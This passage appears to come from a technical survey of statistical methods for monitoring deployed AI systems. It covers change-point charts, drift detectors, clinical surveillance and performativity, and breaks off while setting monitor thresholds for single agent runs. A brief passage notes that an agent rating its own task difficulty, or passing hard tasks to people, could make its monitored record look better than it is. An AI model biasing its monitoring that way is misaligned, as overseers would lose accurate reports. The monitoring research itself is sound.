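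On an unchanged system, the likelihood ratio from any given starting day has at most a 1-in-$A$ chance of ever reaching $A$. A detector with a false-alarm interval of $A$ days therefore needs a threshold of roughly $\ln A$ for the log-likelihood ratio. After the change, the log-likelihood ratio grows by $D$ a day on average, so it takes about $\ln(A)/D$ days to reach the threshold. CUSUM achieves this limit on detection delay as the false-alarm interval grows.

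For a Gaussian mean that shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, $D = \delta^2/2$. With $\delta = 1$ and $A = 465$, the formula gives 12.3 days, compared with CUSUM's actual 10.4. It leaves out terms that matter at ordinary intervals, so it is a better guide to how the delay grows than to its exact length. Lucas and Saccucci list the shortest delays they could achieve with an EWMA chart by choosing the best weight for each case:

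| False-alarm interval (days) | Fall of 0.5 SD | Fall of 1 SD | Fall of 2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.3 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| 500 | 28.7 | 10.2 | 3.5 |
| 5,000 | 47.7 | 15.2 | 4.8 |

Making false alarms fifty times rarer only about doubles the delay, so operators can choose long false-alarm intervals. Small changes take much longer to detect; according to the formula, halving the shift quadruples the delay. In the table, halving the shift multiplies the delay by about 2.5 when the false-alarm interval is 100 days and by more than 3 when it is 5,000 days, so the ratio approaches four only slowly.

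The information per day is proportional to the number of independent probes, so an operator needs 800 probes a day to detect a fall of one point as quickly as 200 detect a fall of two. Adding probes helps less when a disturbance affects a whole run. The 1.5-point server disturbance described earlier lengthens the delay by about half, and extra probes in the same run can't remove that disturbance. Lucas and Saccucci make the same point about chemical plants, where a Shewhart chart would be enough if larger samples could reduce the noise without limit.

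The choice of EWMA weight depends on the chart's purpose. J. S. Hunter had suggested choosing the weight that best forecasts the next observation, which is also the aim when fitting a Kalman filter. Lucas and Saccucci preferred to choose it to suit the shift the chart has to detect. Their approach makes sense for monitoring, because a history without faults contains little information about future faults.

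### Shiryaev's rule and run lengths

Shiryaev's detector assumes that an unchanged system has the same small chance $\rho$ of changing each day. It is a two-mode HMM with the transition matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1-\rho & \rho \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zero means that a changed system cannot return to normal by itself. Applying the forward algorithm to this matrix gives, for the probability $p_t$ that the change has happened,

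$$\tilde p_t = p_{t-1} + (1-p_{t-1})\rho, \qquad p_t = \frac{\tilde p_t\, L_t}{\tilde p_t\, L_t + 1 - \tilde p_t},$$

where $L_t$ is the likelihood ratio for the day's score. This is exactly Shiryaev's recursion, and the earlier example with three successive scores of 172 used it to reach a 56% probability of degradation. Two more such days raise it to 85% and 96%, so an alarm threshold of 95% would take five days.

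*Quickest Change Detection* sets out Shiryaev's result that no rule with the same probability of a false alarm has a shorter average delay, provided the change arrives as the model assumes. If the operator sets the alarm threshold at a 95% probability that the change has happened, and the model is right, at most 5% of alarms come before the change. In simulations with a one-standard-deviation shift and $\rho = 0.01$, the average delay was 13.9 observations at a false-alarm probability of 0.56% and 18.6 observations at 0.056%.

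An operator has to guess $\rho$, the daily chance of a change, but a bad guess does limited harm. In the example of repeated scores of 172, a guess ten times too small would delay the alarm by about a day and a half. The assumed pass rate after the change matters more, because it determines which scores count as evidence of a change.

Adams and MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) removes the need to specify that rate. The hidden state is the *run length*, the time since the last change. Each day the run length either grows by one or drops to zero, and a *hazard function* gives the probability of a drop at each run length. For every possible run length $r_t$, the algorithm estimates the pass rate using only the scores in that run, then checks how well this estimate predicted the new score:

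$$p(r_t, y_{1:t}) = \sum_{r_{t-1}} p(r_t \mid r_{t-1})\; p(y_t \mid r_{t-1}, y^{(r)})\; p(r_{t-1}, y_{1:t-1}).$$

Here $y^{(r)}$ stands for the earlier scores in the current run. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) describes the recursion as essentially the same message passing that HMMs use, with run lengths in place of modes. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) credits Fearnhead and Liu with deriving the method independently. The list of possible run lengths grows by one with each observation, so Adams and MacKay discard those with very low probability, as the 2013 paper describes.

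Suppose a system has averaged 180 for 30 days and then scores 168 three days in a row. There is a 1% chance of a change just before each day's score, and after a change every pass rate is equally likely. The probability of a recent change then rises to 2% after the first low score, 23% after the second and 81% after the third. The HMM that was given the degraded rate of 84% in advance reached 24% after one such score and 91% after two. Without the new rate in advance, detection therefore takes about one day longer in this example.

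The same settings work for any new rate, including an improvement. But *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) notes that the method assumes independent, identically distributed data within each run. A slow decline breaks this assumption, and the method may report it as a series of small jumps.

A non-Bayesian alternative, the generalised likelihood ratio, compares every possible combination of date and size of change and uses the one that best fits the data. According to Xie and colleagues, it usually cannot be updated from the previous day's total alone, so practical versions search only a recent window of dates.

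### Estimated baselines and linked scores

The published false-alarm intervals assume that the operator knows the baseline exactly. An average over 16 days has a standard error of a quarter of a standard deviation, or about half a point. CUSUM responds to an error of that size as it would to a real shift, and its average time to an alarm falls from 465 days to 139, according to Lucas and Saccucci's table. For a Shewhart chart, the same error reduces it only from 370 days to about 280. Underestimating the standard deviation by 10% shortens the false-alarm interval for both methods, to about 144 days for a Shewhart chart and roughly 195 for CUSUM.

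*Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (Ross, Adams and colleagues, 2012) presents a chart that estimates its baseline while it runs. Concept drift is a change in the data that makes a trained model out of date. The chart records 1 for each wrong prediction a classifier makes and 0 for each correct one, and keeps two averages of these values. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) responds quickly to a change, while the plain average of all values so far responds slowly and serves as the baseline. The chart raises an alarm when the EWMA exceeds the baseline by $L$ standard deviations.

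As the estimated baseline changes, the value of $L$ needed to keep a given interval between false alarms changes too. Ross and colleagues simulated the right values in advance and fitted a polynomial to them, so the limit can be calculated at every step. They did this because most detectors of concept drift give the user no control over false alarms. A detector that raises a false alarm every 100 observations on average will raise about five in 500 observations even if nothing has changed, so a user who doesn't know that rate can't tell whether five alarms reflect real changes.

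Anyone who builds this chart should simulate the limits again. At an error rate of 10%, the published polynomials give $L$ = 2.2 for a false-alarm interval of 100 predictions, 3.4 for 400 and 1.9 for 1,000. A longer interval needs a higher limit, so these values can't all be right.

Dependence between scores has a similar effect to an underestimated noise level. If successive daily scores have a correlation of 0.2, sums over many days vary about 22% more than independent scores would, and by a rough calculation CUSUM's false-alarm interval drops from 465 days to about 100. The standard remedy replaces each likelihood ratio with a conditional one:

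$$\ell_t = \ln \frac{f_1(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}{f_0(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})}.$$

When scores depend on earlier ones, the detector measures how unlikely each new score is given those before it. Xie and colleagues report that CUSUM with this measure still achieves the shortest possible detection delay when the interval between false alarms is long, under conditions on how steadily the evidence accumulates. The operator has to supply a model of how the scores depend on each other. For a pass rate that drifts, the Kalman filter already provides one, since it predicts each score from the earlier ones.

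### Evidence that survives repeated looking

A control chart's false-alarm interval already allows for daily checks, but it relies on a model of normal scores. Betting-based tests can work without one. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each observation, bets that the system has changed. The bets must be fair, so the tester can't expect to gain if the system is unchanged. If the chance of reaching 20 units on an unchanged system were above 5%, a tester who stopped on reaching 20 would average more than one unit, which is impossible with fair bets. The chance of ever reaching 20 units on an unchanged system is therefore at most 5%, no matter when the tester looks or stops.

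The test by Richter and colleagues described earlier works this way, but it compares answers from two versions of a model. A monitor of live traffic usually has a single stream of data, and the change may come after a long healthy period.

A single bet is slow to detect a change that comes long after the bet starts. Suppose the wealth is multiplied each day by the likelihood ratio for a one-standard-deviation fall. While the system is healthy, the logarithm of the wealth drops by half a unit a day on average. If the fall comes after 100 days, the wealth takes about another 100 days just to return to the original stake.

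The Shiryaev-Roberts detector avoids this by placing a new stake of one unit every day and adding up the wealth from all the bets. On an unchanged system, the total grows by one a day on average, because the bets are fair and each day adds one unit. It therefore takes at least 1,000 days on average to reach 1,000. CUSUM has a similar interpretation, but keeps only the most successful bet.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, extend this idea to streams of text and images. Before each item arrives, an algorithm uses the earlier items to choose a *witness function*, a score that it expects to be higher after a change. For restaurant reviews, this might be 1 if a review mentions the atmosphere and 0 otherwise. The monitor compares the new item's score, $s_t$, with the average score $\bar s_t$ of a calibration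 set of items from before monitoring began, and updates the total wealth $M_t$:

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})\,\bigl(1 + \lambda_t\,(s_t - \bar s_t)\bigr).$$

The factor $\lambda_t$ sets the size of the bet. An alarm occurs when $M_t$ reaches the desired false-alarm interval.

Suppose $M$ is 10, half the calibration reviews mention the atmosphere, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the next review mentions it, $M$ rises to (10 + 1) × 1.25 = 13.75. Otherwise, $M$ falls to (10 + 1) × 0.75 = 8.25. While half of all reviews mention the atmosphere, the new $M$ averages 11, one more than before. If the share rises to 88%, the new $M$ averages 13.1.

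The algorithm may change its witness function at every step. The bet remains fair because the algorithm chooses the function before seeing the next item and never uses the calibration set to choose. The guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows. With 30 items, the calibration average for a yes-or-no question near 50% has a standard error of nine percentage points, and the resulting error persists, as any baseline error does. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, sets of 30 still gave intervals between false alarms at or above the intended length.

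One study compared adaptive monitors, which learned what to measure, with monitors whose measure was fixed in advance. One adaptive monitor learned from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a text or image. Another asked GPT-4.1-mini to propose yes-or-no questions about what might have changed. An ensemble averaged the outputs of these two monitors.

| Data | Change | Fastest adaptive monitors |
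|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of atmosphere rise from 52% to 88% | Questions, then ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then questions |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then questions |
| Clinical notes | Update to the AI that drafts them | Ensemble and embeddings |

In the reviews, the question-based monitor was only slightly slower than an ideal detector that was given the direction of the change. A fixed monitor aimed at the atmosphere was surprisingly slow, even though atmosphere was the right topic. Its designers had described the topic in a few sample sentences, and the direction between the embeddings of those sentences apparently didn't match the change well.

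The clinical notes came from rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, and included the doctors' edits to the AI's drafts. All the adaptive monitors detected the update much faster than the fixed ones. The questions showed that doctors less often needed to restructure a note or delete irrelevant material after the update, and many rheumatologists agreed that the new drafts were better organised. The alarm correctly signalled a change, but the change was largely an improvement.

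This is good evidence that adaptive monitors can notice changes nobody specified. It is weaker on detection delays in ordinary use, because the team knew the date of the update and built each stream from notes written in the 60 days before and after it. Real notes arrive in order, with weekly patterns and linked patients, while the theory assumes independent items.

### Standard drift detectors

Machine-learning software offers many ready-made drift detectors. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) reviews and tests 15 that track a model's performance. These detectors need correct labels and can miss changes in the data that haven't yet affected accuracy. Detectors that compare the distribution of inputs need no labels, but Khan and Sadaoui consider them more prone to false alarms.

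The Drift Detection Method (DDM) and its successor, the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM), are two popular performance-based detectors. DDM tests for a rise in the error rate, and EDDM measures the number of predictions between errors. Khan and Sadaoui recommend DDM for sudden changes and EDDM for moderately gradual ones, but warn that noise easily triggers EDDM.

EDDM adds two standard deviations to the average distance between errors and raises an alarm when the sum falls below 90% of its highest value so far. At a constant error rate of 10%, the sum has a relative standard error of about 22% after 30 errors. If chance pushes it 20% too high early on, it will later settle at 83% of that peak and trigger an alarm even though the model hasn't changed. The 90% threshold doesn't correspond to any particular interval between false alarms.

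Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?*, compared performance-based and distribution-based detectors on detection delay, false alarms and missed changes. They generated three artificial datasets with both sudden changes and gradual ones lasting 500 to 20,000 samples, and added noise to some. They also used data on Australian electricity prices and American flight delays, for which earlier research had dated the changes.

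In the study, the detectors found no drift in the artificial data when one class of outcomes was more than twice as common as the other, which should worry anyone monitoring rare failures. The best measure of the distance between two distributions also varied, and it was not always the widely used Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The comparison is less informative about false alarms. The artificial data had only two test batches before each change, so a detector that raises a false alarm in one batch out of ten would raise none before the change 81% of the time. Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues also gave each detector its best settings, which an operator can't identify before a change has occurred. An operator has to simulate many years of healthy scores, or replay a long healthy record many times, to measure a false-alarm interval of 465 days.

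## Monitoring clinical AI with methods from disease surveillance

A control chart with a fixed baseline suits a fixed set of probes, but it is less suited to hospital data, where influenza rises every winter, test results arrive late, and some wards have sicker patients than others. Epidemiologists and medical statisticians have methods for all three problems, and the same methods work for AI systems whose operators count errors, complaints or patient outcomes in live use. A harder problem is that doctors who act on a model's warning may prevent the harm it predicted.

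### Baselines that follow the season

The Farrington algorithm compares the latest count with counts from the same time of year. Farrington, Andrews and colleagues (1996), in *A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease*, developed it for weekly infection reports in Britain. With five years of history and a window of three weeks on either side, week 45 has 5 × 7 = 35 reference counts. The algorithm fits a trend to them:

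$$\log \mu_s = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y_s) = \phi\,\mu_s.$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the expected count in week $s$. Independent cases would follow a Poisson distribution, with $\phi = 1$, but infections come in clusters, so $\phi$ is usually larger. The algorithm flags the current count if it exceeds

$$U_t = \hat\mu_t + z\sqrt{\hat\phi\,\hat\mu_t + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu_t)}.$$

The first term under the root is the ordinary variation in counts, and the second is the uncertainty in the baseline. The constant $z$ sets the false-alarm rate.

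Allévius and Höhle (2017), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, describe two safeguards in an algorithm for detecting outbreaks. The algorithm gives past outbreaks less weight, so they don't inflate the alarm threshold. It also drops the trend if the predicted count would exceed every reference count, so a steady rise in cases can't raise the threshold without limit. Allévius and Höhle apply a simplified version to one type of meningococcal disease in Germany. In January 2008 there were 13 cases, below the threshold of 21.1, so there was no alarm.

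A simpler method used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention raises an alarm when a count exceeds the mean of the last seven counts by more than three standard deviations. Allévius and Höhle calculate that it gives a false alarm on 1.55% of days, or one day in 65, rather than the 0.13% one might expect, because seven values give only a rough mean and standard deviation. Small counts raise the false-alarm rate further. If five of the seven counts are 2 and the other two are 1, the rate is 9.5%. Monitoring rare AI failures against the previous week's counts has the same problem.

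Few AI systems stay unchanged for five years, but their use often follows a weekly cycle. Suppose an assistant receives an average of 40 complaints on each weekday and 10 on each weekend day. A three-standard-deviation limit based on all days together is about 75, so 30 complaints on a Sunday would not trigger an alarm. A limit based only on Sundays is about 23, even if the variance is twice the Poisson value, so 30 complaints would trigger one.

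The algorithm tests each week separately, as a Shewhart chart does, so it is slow to notice small, lasting increases. Its strength is that one procedure works for many series. *Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Enki, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2016) used weekly counts for more than 2,000 diseases in England and Wales. With that many series, even a false-alarm rate of 0.135% produces nearly three false alarms a week.

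Smoothing over a weekly cycle also delays detection. *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection* tested an improved Farrington method that sums several days of data. This method had the highest sensitivity and specificity, but another method designed for daily counts typically detected outbreaks two to three days earlier.

### Epidemic and ordinary weeks

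In 1999, Le Strat and Carrat introduced hidden Markov models to disease surveillance, with one state for ordinary weeks and another for epidemic weeks. In the winter of 2014/15, France's public health agency announced the influenza epidemic too late for many hospitals to prepare. It used such a model the following winter.

*Improving regional influenza surveillance through a combination of automated outbreak detection methods* (Pelat, Bonmarin and colleagues, 2017) describes the new system. The system ran the HMM and two seasonal regressions on each of three data sources (emergency departments, emergency doctors and a network of general practitioners), giving nine results. It signalled an epidemic if all nine indicated one, and a "pre-epidemic" level if at least 40% did. When Brittany became the first region to declare an epidemic, 11 others were already on pre-epidemic alert. All but Corsica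 declared one within two weeks.

The system's level differed from the epidemiologists' decision in 44 of 462 region-weeks. The combination that matched their decisions most closely, with 36 differences, used only the two regressions and the data from emergency departments and emergency doctors. Adding the HMM to that combination raised the number of differences to 39. This is weak evidence against the HMM, because the increase is small and the epidemiologists had seen the system's output before deciding.

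An AI operator could combine complaints, a judge model's ratings and probe scores in the same way, using the middle level to trigger extra tests. In *Supervised learning improves disease outbreak detection*, Zacher and Czogiel (2019) trained an HMM on labelled outbreak data. An operator with a dated log of past incidents could do the same, which would also give the fitted modes fixed meanings.

The French agency monitored influenza as a share of emergency visits, because raw counts would have risen whenever more hospitals joined the surveillance system. Similarly, an AI operator should usually track errors per request, because total errors tend to rise with the number of requests.

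### Outcomes that have not arrived yet

General practitioners in the French network could report a case up to 12 days after seeing the patient, so recent figures were always provisional. A *nowcast* estimates the complete count from the reports received so far. If $n$ errors are known and a share $F$ normally arrives by this stage, the estimate and its approximate standard deviation are

$$\hat N = \frac{n}{F}, \qquad \mathrm{SD} \approx \sqrt{\hat N\,\frac{1-F}{F}}.$$

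Suppose a hospital learns of 60% of a model's errors within a week. If it knows of 30 errors after a week, its nowcast of the final count is 30/0.6 = 50, with a standard deviation of 5.8, so the final count will probably be between 38 and 62. After only a day, when the hospital knows of perhaps 10% of the errors, the standard deviation would be 21 and the nowcast would be almost useless.

The next table shows four weeks of predictions, grouped by the week in which the model made them.

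| Age of predictions | Share of errors normally known | Errors known | Nowcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 3 weeks | 96% | 48 | 50 |
| 2 weeks | 84% | 42 | 50 |
| 1 week | 60% | 42 | 70 |

The nowcast shows a rise in errors in the latest week, even though the known errors seem to be declining. An operator can also compare the 42 known errors with the 30 that normally arrive within a week. If the counts are Poisson, 42 is 2.2 standard deviations above 30. Once all the reports are in, a count of 70 would be 2.8 standard deviations above the usual 50, so waiting strengthens the evidence but delays the alarm.

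The nowcast depends on a stable reporting delay. If the hospital speeds up its reporting so that 72% of errors arrive within a week, 50 errors produce 36 early reports and a nowcast of 60. The operator should therefore monitor the delay as a separate series and estimate it from weeks old enough to be complete. For recent weeks, only the quick reports have arrived, which makes the delay look too short.

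A hospital may also confirm errors and correct predictions at different speeds. Suppose a model makes 500 predictions and 50 are wrong. After a week, the hospital knows of 60% of the errors but only 40% of the correct predictions, perhaps because it can't confirm that a patient stayed well until after discharge. It then has 30 errors among 210 known outcomes, which gives an error rate of 14% instead of the true 10%. Dividing the nowcast of 50 errors by all 500 predictions gives the correct rate.

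### Allowing for how ill each patient was

A surgeon who takes the sickest patients will have more deaths than one who takes the healthiest, even if both are equally skilled. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, adapted CUSUM to allow for this. Each patient has an estimated risk of death $p_t$ before the operation. The chart tests whether the odds of death have changed by a factor $R$ for every patient, and adds the score

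$$W_t = y_t \ln R - \ln(1 - p_t + R\,p_t),$$

where $y_t$ is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. As in an ordinary CUSUM, the total can't fall below zero.

The team used 6,994 heart operations at a British centre, where 6.6% of patients died within 30 days. They estimated each patient's risk from the Parsonnet score, a standard rating based on age, kidney function and other factors:

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = -3.68 + 0.077 \times \text{Parsonnet score}.$$

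(The paper prints 0.77, but its risk figures require 0.077, and *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts* gives 0.0768.) The risk of death ranges from 2.5% at a score of zero to 86% at 71. On a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the death of a patient with a score of zero adds 0.67, and survival subtracts 0.024. At a score of 50, death adds only 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. With an alarm threshold of 4.5, the chart would raise a false alarm about once every 9,600 patients, or nine years. If the chart started at zero, it would raise an alarm after seven successive deaths among the lowest-risk patients, compared with 18 among patients with a score of 50.

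Risk adjustment suits live AI traffic with a changing mix of requests. In the earlier example of easy and hard requests, doubling the share of hard ones raised the overall failure rate from 10% to 15%. At 200 requests a day, an ordinary CUSUM tuned to detect a doubling of the odds of failure would rise by about 1.7 a day and cross a threshold of 4.5 in about three days, although the system hasn't changed. The risk-adjusted score falls on average for both easy and hard requests, so a change in the mix alone can't push it steadily upwards.

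The operator needs a way to estimate difficulty. *Debate*, a comparison of charts for monitoring surgeons, notes that the risk model comes before the monitoring. The estimate should also be independent of the system under test. The Parsonnet score leaves out how technically difficult a patient's coronary arteries are to operate on. Steiner and colleagues defend this omission because surgeons who judged the difficulty themselves could inflate the risk and always seem to do better than predicted. An agent that rates the difficulty of its own tasks could create the same bias.

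Monitoring results also depend on whose record a failure goes on. Trainee surgeons at the centre had a death rate of only 2.5%, and an ordinary CUSUM made them look substantially better than their peers. They mostly had straightforward cases, which risk adjustment can allow for. But if serious difficulties arose, a consultant took over and the case went on the consultant's record. An agent that passes difficult tasks to a person can look reliable for the same reason, so the operator should also record the outcomes of tasks that the agent started and handed over.

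If $p_t$ is a clinical model's own prediction, the chart tests whether the model is still calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a nine-year study of models for acute kidney injury in which calibration got worse while the ability to rank patients by risk remained stable. A monitor that checked only the ranking would have missed the decline in calibration.

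### What hospitals monitor

Much of the research on clinical monitors uses simulated faults. *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024) tested CUSUM on a program that looks for signs of cancer in mammograms. The team, led from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), removed noise from the images after a chosen date and tracked the program's specificity, the share of cancer-free cases it classified correctly. With suitable settings, CUSUM quickly detected relatively small drifts with few false alarms. However, the team knew when the drift began, and a hospital can calculate specificity only after it has established who was free of cancer.

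*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes two years of monitoring Control Tower, a Mayo Clinic model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care. The model uses 126 inputs and runs about 80,000 times a day. The monitor had no outcome data. It compared the last two weeks of inputs and predictions with the training data, and counted the predictions made each day. Four people took turns, a month at a time, checking the monitor on Mondays and Thursdays, usually for five to ten minutes.

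The most useful part of the account is a sample of 14 logged errors. Thirteen were technical faults, such as an expired server certificate or a database that stopped responding. The other was a drift in the data. The number of recorded troponin tests, which help diagnose heart damage, gradually fell because clinicians had switched to a laboratory code that the model didn't recognise. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the old input. Retraining the model would have been the wrong response. A simple count of missing values might have found the fault.

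The platform marks an input red if its distribution differs from the training data at the 5% significance level. Even with no real change, about six of the 126 inputs would be red by chance. The team ranks the inputs by their importance to the model, which helps people decide what to investigate but doesn't reduce the number of false alarms.

It is unclear how many clinical AI tools are monitored. The FDA had listed 1,016 AI-enabled medical devices by March 2025, according to Guan and colleagues. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release. The share actually monitored could be higher or lower, because a hospital may monitor a tool whose developer has no plan, and a developer may not carry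 out its plan. The paper describes current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and proposes separate statistical tests for whether the data have changed and whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed amount.

Regulators also have to decide which changes matter. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (2026) argues that AI devices are hard to regulate under rules written for traditional medical devices, and recommends examining how fast and how severe the drift is before choosing a response.

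### When a warning prevents the harm

Even when outcome data are complete and arrive on time, they can mislead if doctors have acted on the model's predictions. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection, if untreated. Doctors treat 80 of them, which lowers their risk to 10%. On average, eight of the treated patients and eight of the 20 untreated patients go into shock. The model predicted 40 cases and the hospital records 16, so a monitor flags the model as greatly overstating the risk. If the hospital then lowers the predictions to match, doctors may stop treating these patients, and cases could rise to 40.

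*Performativity*, the effect of a model's own predictions on the outcomes later used to judge it, can also make a model look better than it is. Control Tower predicts palliative care consultations, and the palliative care team sees its scores. If a high score prompts a consultation, the prediction comes true even when the patient didn't need one.

Looking only at untreated patients doesn't solve the problem, because doctors are more likely to leave low-risk patients untreated. Suppose that without treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 5 of 100 low-risk patients would come to harm. The model predicts harm for all the high-risk patients and none of the low-risk ones.

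| Among untreated patients | Doctors treat 20% of the high-risk group | Doctors treat 80% of the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients, and number harmed | 80, of whom 32 | 20, of whom 8 |
| Low-risk patients, and number harmed | 100, of whom 5 | 100, of whom 5 |
| Wrong predictions | 53 of 180 (29%) | 17 of 120 (14%) |

The error rate halves because doctors come to trust the model, not because the model improves. If they lost that trust, the rate would double and trigger a false alarm. However, the share of untreated patients who come to harm stays at 40% in the high-risk group and 5% in the low-risk group.

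### A CUSUM for untreated patients

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues therefore monitor the outcomes of untreated patients at each level of predicted risk (*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, 2024). Their main example is TREWS, a system that predicts septic shock under standard care. They prove that a monitor can ignore the treated patients if either of two assumptions holds.

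*Conditional exchangeability* means that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This holds if doctors rely only on the prediction, even if their trust in it changes, but fails if a doctor treats a patient because the patient looks worse than the record suggests. If the characteristic that prompted treatment is in the record, the monitor can compare patients who share both that characteristic and the same predicted risk.

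Under *time-constant selection bias*, doctors can use information that isn't in the record, provided the resulting bias stays the same. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 40% have a true risk of 40%, but only 30% of the untreated ones come to harm because doctors treat the sickest. If the true risk rises to 50% and the bias remains ten points, the rate of harm among untreated patients rises to 40%. The monitor detects the full ten-point increase but can't measure the true risk.

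The monitor compares each outcome with the risk expected from earlier data. In the version based on log-odds, the chart is

$$C_t = \max_{t' \le t} \left\| \sum_{i=t'}^{t} (Y_i - \hat p_i)\, Z_i \right\|.$$

$Y_i$ is 1 if untreated patient $i$ comes to harm and 0 otherwise, and $\hat p_i$ is the expected risk, estimated only from earlier patients. If the expected risk is 40%, a patient who comes to harm contributes 0.6 and one who doesn't contributes −0.4. The list $Z_i$ can contain a constant and the model's prediction, so that the sums show both general shifts and shifts concentrated at high or low predicted risks. The bars mean that the absolute values of these sums are added together, and the maximum is taken over every possible starting date. This chart doesn't require the user to specify the size or direction of the change, whereas Steiner's chart requires a choice of the factor $R$.

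The alarm threshold must change as doctors treat different patients and the baseline estimate improves. At each step, a computer simulates outcomes for the same untreated patients many times, assuming no change, and sets the threshold so that a planned share of simulations cross it. For example, with 5,000 simulations, 100 steps and a 10% probability of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, five more simulations cross at each step. A chart that runs indefinitely uses the time between false alarms instead of a total probability.

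In simulations, Feng and colleagues compared the chart with a Bayesian change-point method and a CUSUM that weights each untreated patient by the inverse of that patient's probability of going untreated. When doctors' trust was low or moderate, the chart was substantially more likely to detect the change than either of the other methods. When trust was high, it did about as well as the Bayesian method, and the weighted CUSUM never detected the change.

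The simulation settings explain why. A patient with a predicted risk of 73% had a 50% chance of going untreated with low trust, 27% with moderate trust and 0.25% with high trust. In the high-trust case, the weighted method therefore counts each such untreated patient as 400 patients. No statistical method can recover much information about a group that doctors almost always treat. When the model's predictions also became wrong for low-risk patients, whom doctors often left untreated, trust made little difference to the delay.

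The chart also raised more false alarms than planned when there were few baseline patients. When the selection bias changed at the same moment as the patients' risk, the chance of detection fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider such a coincidence unlikely, because doctors would have to know exactly when the model got worse. But a pandemic, a new treatment guideline or a software update can affect patients and doctors at the same time.

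Their test on real data covers such a period. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, using surgical records from January 2018 to May 2019. They then replayed later records to simulate live monitoring, using 200 patients as a baseline and starting in mid-December 2019. Both the new chart and the Bayesian method raised an alarm in late 2020. Feng and colleagues suggest three possible causes: the department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and COVID-19 had affected patients' health.

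The alarm is plausible, but the test is a weak check on the method. The threshold allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm, and nobody knows the true date of a change. The test also assumed that, among patients with the same prediction, treatment was unrelated to how they would have fared without it. Because the test replayed past data, the doctors had chosen treatments without seeing the predictions, and they may well have used information the model lacked. A change in how they prescribed drugs could then look like a change in the model's accuracy.

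In a second replay, the team retrained a model after every ten patients. The monitoring raised no alarm, and the model's ability to rank patients rose from 0.54 to 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But monitoring began only in October 2020, so the result can't show that retraining would have prevented the earlier alarm.

Feng and colleagues also extend the method to models that predict the outcome under each treatment. The monitor can then use data from treated patients too, but this requires a corresponding assumption about how doctors choose each treatment. The researchers suggest using other data sources to reduce the effect of doctors' trust.

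Where the harm is minor, an operator can hide a random share of warnings to collect outcomes that the warnings did not affect. Conditional exchangeability then holds by design because the hidden warnings are chosen at random. For example, a company could hide 5% of a model's warnings that a software change will fail a later test. With 200 warnings a week at a predicted risk of 40%, it would get ten unaffected outcomes a week. After 13 weeks, the measured failure rate would still have a standard error of 4.3 percentage points. In a hospital, a patient could die if a warning of septic shock were hidden.

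## Watching one agent run step by step

An agent that books a trip or repairs a program may finish in 30 steps, each with some reasoning, a tool call and the tool's result. An alarm is most useful during the run, when the operator can still stop the agent from sending an email or deleting a file. The CUSUM chart for daily scores took 10.4 observations on average to detect a fall of one standard deviation. That delay is about a third of a 30-step run, so if a fault began at step 25, the run would usually end before the chart detected it.

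Because runs are short and each starts afresh, an operator should measure false alarms by the share of healthy runs that ever raise one. The average interval between alarms suits a series that continues indefinitely. A CUSUM that averages 465 steps between false alarms would trigger one during about 5% of healthy 30-step runs, or about 50 times a day for an operator with 1,000 such runs a day.

### A threshold for the whole run

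Suppose a monitor gives every step a score, with higher scores for more suspicious steps. A run raises an alarm if its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the operator can set the threshold from the highest scores of past successful runs. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, work out how many such runs the operator needs. To be confident, with a $\delta$ chance of error, that at most a share $\alpha$ of successful runs will raise an alarm, the number of runs $n$ must satisfy

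$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta.$$

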